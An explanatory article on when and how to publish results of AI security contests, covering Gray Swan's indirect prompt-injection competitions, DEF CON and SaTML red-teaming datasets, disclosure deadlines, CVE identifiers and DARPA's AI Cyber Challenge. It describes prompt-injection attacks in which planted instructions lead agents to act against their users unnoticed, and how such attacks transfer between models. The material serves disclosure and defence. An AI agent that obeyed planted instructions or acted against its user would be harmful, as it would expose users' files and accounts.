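# Delayed publication of AI security competition results: embargoes, bounties and incident registries

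## What is held back, who is involved and why timing matters

AI security competitions pay outsiders to attack AI systems, or to use AI to attack ordinary software. The results are useful both to the people who repair those systems and to people who want to break them. Organisers therefore often delay publication, withholding some material or showing it only to certain readers while repairs go on. The practice comes from software security, where people have argued about it since at least the early 1990s.

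*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 AI models on a platform run by Gray Swan AI. The entrants planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file, and tried to make the agent act against its user without the user noticing. Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model was vulnerable. The organiser then had thousands of working attacks, most of them on current commercial models, and had to decide what to publish.

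Gray Swan lets anyone download the evaluation kit, without the attack texts, and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning its internal parameters are free to download. Gray Swan gave the participating AI companies the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones. It gave everything to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

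### What a competition leaves behind

An artefact is anything a competition produces that the organiser could publish: attack texts, transcripts, test environments, tools, scores, written reports. Some artefacts are much more useful to an attacker than others. A reader can learn little from the success rates in Gray Swan's contest (0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro) beyond which model is easier to attack. Attack texts are more useful because reusing them takes no skill.

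Attack texts also work on products other than the one they were written for. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks across all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5, which probably explains why the public sample came from Qwen. But choosing Qwen attacks offers less protection than these results suggest. An attack did not always work a second time even on the model it had already beaten, and the researchers warn that one run per model can give unreliable results, so an attack that failed once on a closed model might succeed on another try. The choice also does not protect people who use Qwen.

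Even a description of an attack can be worth withholding. To prevent misuse, Dziemian and colleagues only outline a template that produced 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Besides the risk of misuse, developers who can see the attacks may tune their models to those attacks and no others. In an earlier and larger Gray Swan contest, in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) planned to run the resulting benchmark as a private leaderboard, partly to avoid such tuning. The attacks also worked on two models that were not in the contest, so they are useful to attackers and defenders beyond the models they were collected on.

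### Vulnerabilities, flaws, exploits and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a system's security. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads data they should not, alters it, or stops others from using the system.

Much that goes wrong with AI falls outside that definition. A hiring model that marks down one group of applicants, for example, may break no security rule. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the purpose and limits its makers have defined. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, instead define a flaw in terms of written or unwritten policies on safety, security and other unwanted effects. Under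 their definition, every vulnerability is also a flaw. A single mistake usually is not, because people expect AI models to make some. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where reporting one missed email is not useful but reporting an easy, repeatable way past the filter is.

An exploit is anything that takes advantage of a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability handling, defines it as software in *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents*, but with language models the exploit is often a paragraph of prose that anyone can paste.

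An incident is an event, not a weakness that might lead to one. CERT/CC counts attempted violations of a security policy as incidents, while Longpre and colleagues require that harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. For AI systems, the working definition is an event in which the system caused harm or nearly did.

If an assistant that reads its user's email will obey instructions from strangers, it has a vulnerability. An email that triggers this behavior is an exploit. An incident occurs when such an email reaches a real customer and the assistant forwards private files. Gray Swan's entrants wrote thousands of exploits, but in test environments where no real user could be harmed.

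### CVE identifiers

Software security has a shared naming system for vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A CVE ID is a label for one vulnerability, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number of at least four digits. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* gives the example CVE-2014-12345. A CVE record is the public entry for that ID, with a short description and references. People loosely say "a CVE", but the CVE Program's *Terminology* marks the bare word as ambiguous.

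The CVE programme authorises many organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign its identifiers. A large share are vendors that number the vulnerabilities in their own products. The authority closest to the product decides first whether to assign an identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the programme directs another authority to decide.

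An authority can assign an ID before a vulnerability is public, which is useful during an embargo (a period in which those who know of a vulnerability agree to keep its details private). The finder and vendor can then refer to the same vulnerability without confusion, and the record can appear on the day of disclosure. If nobody ever discloses the vulnerability, the authority must reject the ID. The programme imposes no disclosure policy, and an authority can assign an ID even if there is no fix.

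AI products are eligible for an ID, because the rules forbid authorities to decide based only on the type of technology. The rules also advise against treating behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability, so a biased answer would not normally get an ID.

An ID gives little indication of how dangerous a vulnerability is. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 new IDs that year by 18 September. In the same article, the security executive Matt Hartman points out that defenders still need to know whether attackers can use, or are using, the weakness. The wait for an ID also varies from almost no time to weeks or months, according to Eylam Milner, whose company assigns them, in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

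### Who gains and who loses from delay

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the roles in ordinary disclosure, including the finder, the vendor, the coordinator and the deployer, who must install the fix. A competition adds an organiser and sponsors.

The finders are the entrants. Delay means they lose public credit, or at least wait longer for it, and someone else may publish the same discovery first. But reporting privately gives them evidence of good faith if a dispute with the vendor turns legal. The organiser holds the whole collection of results. Delay keeps its test usable for longer, but until publication other researchers cannot check the results by reproducing them.

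A delay gives vendors and the maintainers of open-source projects time to repair their products. It also spares vendors bad press for a while, and some would prefer that the results never came out. Sponsors pay for the contest, and their interest depends on who they are. In Gray Swan's contest, AI companies were both sponsors and vendors. Anthropic proposed the competition, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. This gave the organiser direct contact with people who could fix the models. It also gave companies whose products had failed a role in the design and the write-up, which matters when judging the release.

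Downstream users, the people and businesses that run the product or build on it, have the most at stake but are usually left out of the discussion. Delay protects them while the vendor works on a fix, as long as attackers don't know about the weakness. If attackers already know, delay benefits them because users remain exposed and unaware.

A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, carries reports between the other parties. Its job gets harder as more parties join and the embargo lengthens, because a leak becomes more likely. AI contests particularly need a coordinator. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so a finder whose attack works on six companies' models has to report it six times.

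### Full, private and coordinated disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability to everyone at once, typically with working exploit code and sometimes without warning the vendor. Its defenders argue that attackers may already know about the vulnerability, that users deserve the chance to protect themselves, and that publicity makes vendors fix it faster.

Private disclosure means reporting a weakness to the vendor, who decides whether to tell the public. Most bug bounties (programmes that pay for reported weaknesses) still require this, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a post by the disclose.io project.

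Coordinated disclosure begins with the same private report, but the parties expect the details to become public, normally once a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also describes limited publication, which gives the public enough information to take precautions but withholds the exploit code. Gray Swan's release is close to this limited form.

People have argued over these modes since at least 1992, when the programmer Wietse Venema was pressing the case for full disclosure, according to flyingpenguin's personal blog post *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*. The weakness of private reporting was that a vendor could accept the report and do nothing.

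CERT/CC responded by announcing that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It could change the date if attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability or if the problem required changing an established standard. The critic Alan Paller told Government Technology that any such wait helped attackers, who did not need 45 days. CERT/CC defended the deadline as already tough for a large organisation to meet. It also refused to distribute exploits, because in its experience their misuse harms far more people than the exploits help.

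Ten years later, Google's security team complained of the same delays. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) wrote that vendors increasingly invoked "responsible disclosure", by then researchers' term for private reporting, to put off repairs, sometimes for years, while attackers using the same tools found the same weaknesses. They proposed a limit of 60 days for a critical weakness in widely used software, after which the researcher would publish an analysis and any workaround. In September 2010 they added that the limit was not meant as a punishment, and that past a certain point users are better off knowing enough to switch a service off or restrict access to it. Google moved to 90 days in 2015, which is now a common default. The word "responsible" has since become less popular. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls it too vague, because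 the goal should be a fix that reaches users, and informing the vendor may not achieve that.

### The timeline of a vulnerability

Five events recur in the handling of vulnerabilities. The dates below follow a real case, except for the fix date, which is invented. *Reporting Transparency*, a public list kept by Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, shows that the team reported a weakness in Apple's macOS on 30 October 2026, with a deadline 90 days later. Under the terms Google Project Zero (2019) attaches to its reports, the team publishes 30 days after a fix if the fix comes before the deadline.

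| Moment | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder knows; attackers may or may not | Before 30 October 2026 |
| Report | The vendor knows, and the deadline starts to run | 30 October 2026 |
| Fix available | Users can protect themselves; attackers can study the fix for clues | 1 December 2026 (assumed) |
| Fix installed | Users become safe, one by one | From 1 December 2026 |
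| Details published | Anyone can learn how the weakness works | 31 December 2026, or 28 January 2027 if no fix appears |

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and being installed. It can have several stages. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes fixes that a supplier has delivered to a device maker but that the device maker has not yet built into its product. The device's owner gets no benefit from the fix until the update is installed. When a company hosts its own AI model, the gap can shrink to almost nothing because the company changes the model for everybody at once. However, Cattell and colleagues note that users cannot easily see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after a repair.

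The order of events can also vary, and attacks can start at any point in the timeline. Among 312 cases in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came before disclosure in 268 and after it in 19, and seven had no fix.

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct these dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to do so for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. In open records, they found a disclosure date for 98%, a fix date for 16% and the date of the report to the vendor for none. Without that last date, outsiders can't tell how long a vendor had to act, so an organiser who publishes it adds information that open records lack.

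### What secrecy and publication can each do

Secrecy protects users only while attackers do not know the weakness, and nobody running an embargo can be certain of that. Publication helps only people who can act on it. An older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, summarised by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, provides evidence on both points. It used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected those targets. After disclosure the volume of attacks rose, in the worst case by a factor of about 100,000. The sample is small and leaves out every weakness that stayed unused while it was secret.

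CERT/CC concludes from earlier research that neither immediate disclosure to everyone nor permanent secrecy is best for society, which leaves the questions of how much to release, to whom and when. For a contest like Gray Swan's, the answers depend largely on what each recipient could do with the material. A company that trains a model can use the attack texts to repair it. A business that only runs an agent on that model cannot repair it, but it can limit which files and accounts the agent may access. To do that, it needs a clear warning but not the attack texts.

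## Setting release terms and sorting competition results

The best time to decide what a contest will publish is before it opens. Afterwards, the companies whose models failed have a reason to ask for delay, and the organiser may be unable to reach hundreds of entrants for permission. The terms need to cover what entrants consent to, which licence the data will carry, what sponsors may see or delay, and when the results will be published even if nothing has been fixed. Sorting the results later is easier when these terms are already set.

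### Consent, licence and entrants' own copies

Researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere ran a two-round contest for the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning. Teams first wrote defences to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets behind one another's defences. In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) reproduce the notice that entrants saw in the rules and the chat window. Anyone who used the interface accepted that the organisers could use the conversations for research and might make them public. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that participants accepted that all chats would become public. Only the first wording lets an organiser hold back a transcript that turns out to be dangerous, and an entrant who cares about credit or privacy would also want to know which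 one applies.

The same organisers changed their rules several times during the contest, and their paper gives only their best approximation of the final text. The changes did not affect the dataset, but an organiser who may later have to prove what entrants or sponsors agreed to should keep a dated copy of every version.

The data was released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter or sell the material as long as they keep the licence notice. In practice, nobody can recall such a release. An organiser who wants recipients to delete the data later, or keep it private for a time, needs a signed agreement with each of them instead.

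Entrants also keep copies of the attacks they wrote. At the 2023 DEF CON exercise, described below, the organisers supplied secured laptops partly to reduce the temptation to bypass the agreed disclosure process. An organiser can't control the computers of entrants who work from home, so the terms should set how long entrants must keep their attacks private and when they may publish them under their own names.

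Contest systems can also record data by accident. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the DEF CON organisers says that a hurried repair to the login page put users' email addresses and passwords into web addresses, which were then recorded in the organisers' security logs. The organisers promptly removed the passwords. Such logs also belong on the list of artefacts to delete.

### What sponsors may see and delay: DEF CON 2023

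In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, sent more than 165,000 messages to AI models from eight companies, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They were red-teaming the models, which means testing a system by attacking it. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised the exercise with the nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence.

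The organisers negotiated from a weak position. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, critics were posting its failures online without first warning OpenAI, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff assumed the organisers were more such critics. AI Village recounts that by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. A successful trial event and White House support brought the companies back, with two further requirements: the organisers would hide which company had made which model, and disclosure would wait until six months after the event. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

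A week before the event, the organisers announced the release terms in Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. Researchers could have the data from mid- to late September 2023 if they agreed to let the stakeholders review any paper by 10 January 2024, keep it unpublished until 10 February, and delete the data by 15 February. Everyone else would get the full dataset in August 2024.

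These terms have two strengths. Stakeholders had the right to review a paper, but the announcement mentions no right to block one. The release dates also applied whether or not a company had fixed anything, so a company gained nothing by stalling. The deletion rule is harder to defend, because a researcher who published on 10 February had five days to use the data to answer questions, and after that, under the announced plan, outsiders could not have checked the paper until August.

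The organisers seem to have released the data sooner than they promised. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the final report, which covers more than 17,000 conversations. The report describes the dataset as "semi-public" and refers readers to Humane Intelligence's GitHub page. OODA Loop's article appeared before the 2024 spring and summer security conferences, so the data was apparently available in some form before August. The term "semi-public" suggests that some restriction remained.

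The sponsors' influence is clearer in the report's content. Staff of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the exercise, were among its authors, and all the partners saw it before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent, but acknowledges that the lack of company labels in the data made the results hard to analyse. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra safety layers. An average across such a mixture is a poor guide to any one product, and without the labels an outsider cannot tell whether a particular company has since fixed its model.

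The same community chose much simpler terms for the following year's contest. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village promised that all data would be public shortly after the conference. The vendor would accept or reject each report, and independent experts would help settle disputes. The contest appears to have involved a single vendor, so there was probably less to negotiate.

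### Setting a date that holds

Release terms need to say what happens if the publication date arrives and the weakness is still there. In ordinary software, the usual practice is to publish anyway. The rule matters even more for AI models because their flaws are often hard to fix completely, so a promise to publish "once the problem is fixed" could delay release for ever. An organiser can publish everything on the date, publish a general description but withhold the attack texts, or allow one extension of a stated length. Any of these can work if the terms specify it beforehand.

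Without a binding release date, a report can go unpublished, as happened after a red-teaming exercise in October 2024. Humane Intelligence held the exercise in Arlington, Virginia, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes it as part of a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of systems that included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video generator, and wrote a report that NIST did not publish.

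According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED article, unnamed sources said that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had also been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of government may be only part of the reason. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. One participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never came out and pointedly notes that the month was January 2025.

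Fear of misuse cannot explain why the whole report stayed unpublished. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exercise was meant both to assess the models and to find out whether NIST's own list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for testers. According to The Decoder, participants found some categories on the list too vague to use. Attackers would gain nothing from that finding, but it would have helped anyone else testing AI systems against the same list. If the organisers had divided the report into parts in advance and set a release date for each, there would at least have been a separate case for publishing this finding.

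Later publications fill little of the gap. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, describe the design of the exercise but give no findings, and they call the partner only "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". In November 2025 NIST (2025) published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, a report on a related pilot, in which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe seven applications tested in scenarios about television spoilers, meal planning and route finding. This does not appear to be the missing report, because the scenarios resemble those of an online round held before the conference, whereas the Arlington teams attacked office software. Even the number of participants is uncertain. The Decoder puts it at around 40, while Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose the participants from the 30 best scorers among 457 people enrolled online.

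Neither account mentions an agreed publication date. A date alone might not have been enough, because the government could have let it pass without publishing. A publication date is binding only if someone outside the sponsoring body has a copy of the material and written permission to publish it when the date comes.

### Sorting what comes out

After the contest closes, the organiser assigns each artefact to a release tier, which sets who may see it and from what date. The choice of tier usually depends on four things: whether the artefact works on a system in use, whether it also works on other systems, whether anyone can fix the weakness, and what researchers lose without the artefact.

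The SaTML organisers released all 137,063 conversations, all 44 accepted defences and the software that ran the contest. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that other people could use the data to develop stronger attacks, or to train a model that breaks deployed defences automatically. They published anyway because they judged that the contest's narrow focus made the risks very limited, and smaller than the benefit to research. The argument is good for that contest because the secrets were invented six-character strings and the defences were competition entries, although the underlying models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) were in real use. It would be much weaker for a contest whose entrants attack agents that handle email and payments.

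An attack that beats a model in a contest can still fail against the product. In its 2026 contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run around their models. A successful attack there shows a weakness in the model that the product may not share. Until someone tests the product, it is safer to assume that the product is vulnerable too.

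**Transfer.** An organiser can find out whether an attack works on other models only by running it on them, and the number of runs matters. Suppose an attack succeeds one time in twenty on each of ten closed models. If the organiser tries it once on each model, the chance that it fails every time is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so most such attacks would pass as harmless. With ten tries on each model, the chance falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Dziemian and colleagues chose their 95 public attacks after only one run per model, because the volume made more runs impractical.

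Attacks can also keep working on newer models than the ones they were written for. Dziemian and colleagues tried their selected set of 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. About 16% worked, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a large improvement, but more than 400 attacks still worked. Organisers cannot assume that a model's next version will make the old data safe to publish, and should rerun the attacks before each release date.

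Early access is most useful to people who can fix the weakness. In the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, AI tools looked for weaknesses in open-source programs, whose maintainers can issue patches. When an attack works on nine language models with several owners, the release terms should say who counts as an owner. Gray Swan promised attack data to the "lab partners" in its contest. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as collaborators on the test scenarios, but the models under attack also came from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A company that did not help run a contest still has customers who need the repair, so it should get the data on attacks against its own models on the same day as the partners.

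**Loss to research.** Failed attacks are easy to overlook, but nobody can recompute a success rate from the successes alone. The SaTML dataset includes 131,602 conversations in which the attacker did not get the secret and 5,461 in which the attacker did. It also records which team held each conversation, so researchers can follow how a team's approach developed. The DEF CON organisers chose not to link sessions by the same person, which protected participants but ruled out that kind of study.

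Redacting results is a compromise between publishing them in full and withholding them. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) took legal advice before publishing successful attacks by human red-teamers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They removed many items on biological, chemical and computer security. From the rest, they deleted the models' replies but kept the attackers' messages. Deleting replies makes sense when the danger lies in what the model reveals, although readers can no longer confirm that an attack worked. In attacks on agents, the danger is usually in the attack text, so an organiser would instead publish the agent's actions and remove the message that caused them.

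### Keeping the attack texts back

An organiser can publish a detailed paper and still keep much hidden, as Gray Swan's two contests show. The company built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a standard set of attacks for comparing models, from the more than 60,000 successful attacks in its spring 2025 contest. A stricter automatic judge first filtered these attacks, and the team then selected up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour, which gave 4,700 attacks across 44 behaviours.

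The published release plan for the ART benchmark is unclear about what will be private, though people often describe the whole benchmark that way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* mentions releasing the benchmark and later mentions releasing "the test cases along with a private leaderboard". The stated reasons for keeping part of it private are the risks of tuning and misuse. A "test case" could mean a scenario alone or a scenario with a working attack, and the difference matters greatly when judging the risk. Release terms should cover scenarios, attack texts, scoring code and results separately.

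Gray Swan was more precise for the 2026 contest, saying that its public test kit omits only the attack texts. Researchers can still use the kit to try their own attacks on any model. The 95 public attacks are about 3.5% of the selected set, and anyone can ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model against the whole set.

Both papers also include excerpts from attacks as examples. A few excerpts do far less harm than thousands of complete texts, but an organiser who restricts access to a dataset should also check the report, slides and blog posts against the same tiers.

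### The replication objection

Withholding the attacks prevents other researchers from repeating the measurement, including checking the automatic judge used in the 2026 contest. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack's success depended at least partly on this judge, which scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10. An attack passed if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Some of the 8,648 successes may be false if the judge was too lenient, and the models may be more vulnerable than the results suggest if it was too strict. Outsiders can test the judge on new attacks but cannot check how it scored the original ones.

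These figures matter outside research. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) observe in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that practitioners and regulators treat red-teaming as a key way to find and reduce the risks of AI, although it remains unclear what the term covers. A regulator who relies on a contest's headline number needs to know that someone independent could check it. Published evidence was already scarce. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that companies rarely disclose vulnerabilities of this kind, and that most of the data from Gandalf, a popular online game in which players try to extract a secret word from a chatbot, stayed private.

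Some also complain that the arrangement is unfair. Before the next contest, a partner company can train against the attacks it received, while a start-up outside the arrangement has only the 95 public ones. If the partner then scores better, part of the improvement may come from having seen the data.

Gray Swan offers two remedies. The first is evaluation on request, which gives an outsider a score on the full set without revealing the attacks. This is useful to the start-up, which can at least learn how weak its model is, but much less useful to a sceptic, because the same organiser runs the same attacks through the same judge and any mistake in the original scoring will be repeated.

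The second is to keep holding contests. The team plans quarterly updates, each with new scenarios and the latest models. Fresh attacks reduce the advantage of having trained on old ones, and once a newer set is in use, the organiser has less reason to keep the previous one secret. New contests are still only a partial answer. They make the old figures less important but cannot confirm them, because each contest draws different people to different scenarios.

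The two government institutes that received the full data offer a stronger check, because neither sells a model. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has already written publicly about a contest it ran with Gray Swan, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But both institutes also advised on the contest's scoring and scenarios, so they are not entirely outside reviewers. What happened to the Arlington report is also a reason not to rely on a government body alone.

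The objection about checking therefore holds despite the risk of misuse. An organiser can withhold attacks from the public while letting a few independent researchers examine all of them under a signed agreement, much as the DEF CON organisers planned in 2023. A better agreement would let those researchers keep the data until the public release.

### A worked release plan

Suppose a contest closes on 1 March 2027. Its 300 entrants made 50,000 attempts on nine models, of which 2,000 succeeded. Six of the models are commercial and in service, one is a commercial model that its maker withdraws on closing day, and two are open-weight. Under the rules, each company receives its own results within a week and has 14 days to comment on the report, but cannot block it. The rules also allow one 90-day extension for attacks that still work on the release date.

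The organiser tests for transfer in two stages, because the ideal test, running all 2,000 attacks ten times on each of the six commercial models in service, would take 120,000 runs, more than twice the number of attempts in the contest. In the first stage, the organiser runs each attack once on each model, which takes 12,000 runs, and finds 750 attacks that work on none of them. Only these get ten more runs per model, another 45,000 in total. In these extra runs, 100 of the 750 attacks work on at least one model. The other 650 seem safe to release early, of which 150 work only on the withdrawn model and 500 work on the open-weight ones.

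The other 1,350 attacks work on at least one commercial model in service. Of these, 250 go into a stricter tier because they are near-copies of a few texts that succeed on most of the models. The remaining 1,100 are due for publication one year after the contest. If the attack success rate on the companies' models falls by then in the same proportion as Gemini's did, from 45% to 16%, about 390 of the 1,100 will still work. The organiser would publish the other 710 on the first date and the 390 after the extension. The public would have 1,360 of the 2,000 successful attacks (68%) by 1 March 2028 and 1,750 by 30 May.

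| Artefact | Who sees it early | Public from | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report with totals, success rates, rules and scoring method | Companies, from 8 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | Warns users and gives attackers little |
| Test environments and scoring code, without attack texts | Nobody | 31 March 2027 | Lets researchers try attacks of their own |
| 150 attacks that work only on the withdrawn model | Its maker, from 8 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | The model has no users left to protect |
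| 500 attacks that work on open-weight models but on no commercial model in service | Developers of those models, from 8 March 2027 | 30 May 2027 | Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so users get 60 days after the report to restrict what their agents may do |
| One vulnerability in an open-source mail library that the test environment used | The library's maintainer, from 1 March 2027 | When a fix is out, or 30 May 2027 at the latest | The maintainer can patch it |
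| 1,100 attacks on commercial models in service | Each company, for its own models, from 8 March 2027; independent researchers under agreement, from 1 June 2027 | 1 March 2028, or 30 May 2028 for those that still work | Companies get a year, and outsiders can check the results meanwhile |
| 48,000 failed attempts | The same researchers, from 1 June 2027 | 30 May 2028 | Needed to recompute success rates, but some may work on other models |
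| 250 near-identical attacks that work on most models | All the companies and two government institutes, from 8 March 2027; the same researchers, from 1 June 2027 | General description on 31 March 2027; the organiser reviews the texts every six months and publishes each decision | Anyone could reuse them, and no single company can fix the weakness |
| Entrants' contact details, payment details and login records | Organiser only | Never; the organiser deletes them on 1 September 2027 | Of no use to researchers and harmful if they leak |

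## Releasing tools that find vulnerabilities: the AI Cyber Challenge

Gray Swan could publish its findings and withhold the attack texts. The AI Cyber Challenge posed a different problem because its main outputs were working programs that search software for vulnerabilities and write fixes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. DARPA wanted open-source projects to adopt the programs, so it required the finalists to publish them, which also made them available to anyone who wants to attack those projects.

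### Planted vulnerabilities in real software

The organisers copied real open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted vulnerabilities in most of the copies. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that combines AI models with conventional testing tools and works without human help. Seven of the 42 teams in the 2024 semifinal reached the 2025 final.

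The fullest account of the final is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organise the contest. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models. Some tasks covered a whole codebase and others only a proposed change to it.

To prove that it had found a vulnerability, a system had to produce an input that crashed the software through a harness, a small piece of test code that passes data to one part of a program. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a proof was worth up to two points and a working patch up to six, and both values fell by half as the deadline approached. Systems also earned points for vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

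DARPA multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of accurate submissions. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The penalty was mild, but without it Theori would have finished second.

### Publication as a condition of the prize

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required each finalist to release both its semifinal and its final system under a recognised open-source licence. A team that refused could not accept the $2 million semifinal prize, enter the final or collect a final prize of $4 million, $3 million or $1.5 million. Earlier awards of $1 million to small businesses did not have this condition.

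Finalists had two weeks after the final to publish their systems, and DARPA could publish on behalf of any team that did not. DARPA could do this because teams had to hand over all the code needed to build and run their systems. No comparable arrangement appears in accounts of the Arlington red-teaming exercise.

The condition exempted intellectual property that predated the contest and commercial products that the teams' systems relied on. The second exemption covered most of the AI models. Only one team used open-source models that it had trained further, so most of the published code depends on a model that another company sells.

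### Results and cost

Together the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported that 70 had been planted and later corrected the number to 63. The correction raises the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%.

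Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard fuzzer, which feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks, on the same challenges under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, probably because AI models could read the code and work out what kind of input the program required.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In the slides for the prize ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney defines this as the cost of one successful submission: a proof that a vulnerability exists, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. Several submissions could concern the same vulnerability, so $152 is not the cost of finding one.

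The slides also list total spending on computing and AI models as $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted vulnerabilities and the 18 real ones that DARPA had counted by then. This is a better guide to what a discovery cost in 2025, although it includes patching and seven teams doing much of the same work.

### Reporting the real vulnerabilities

An organiser can normally publish a planted vulnerability at once, because it exists only in a copy of the software that nobody uses. A real vulnerability affects software that people are running, so the maintainers need to hear about it privately first.

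The two kinds were hard to separate in this contest. The organisers had made most of the challenge vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on past cases, but Zhang and colleagues mention that a small number were real and previously unknown. Some of these had turned up while the organisers were preparing the contest, and others came from unreported results of OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source projects. The copied code also contained the real vulnerabilities that the systems later found. A log or a crash input from the contest could therefore lead an attacker straight to a weakness in current software, so the whole archive needed checking before release.

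The semifinal turned up one real vulnerability, which Team Atlanta found in the database engine SQLite. It was reported through the project's usual process, and the developers fixed it (Openwall, 2024). The final turned up many more, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) to handle them. OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to check each one.

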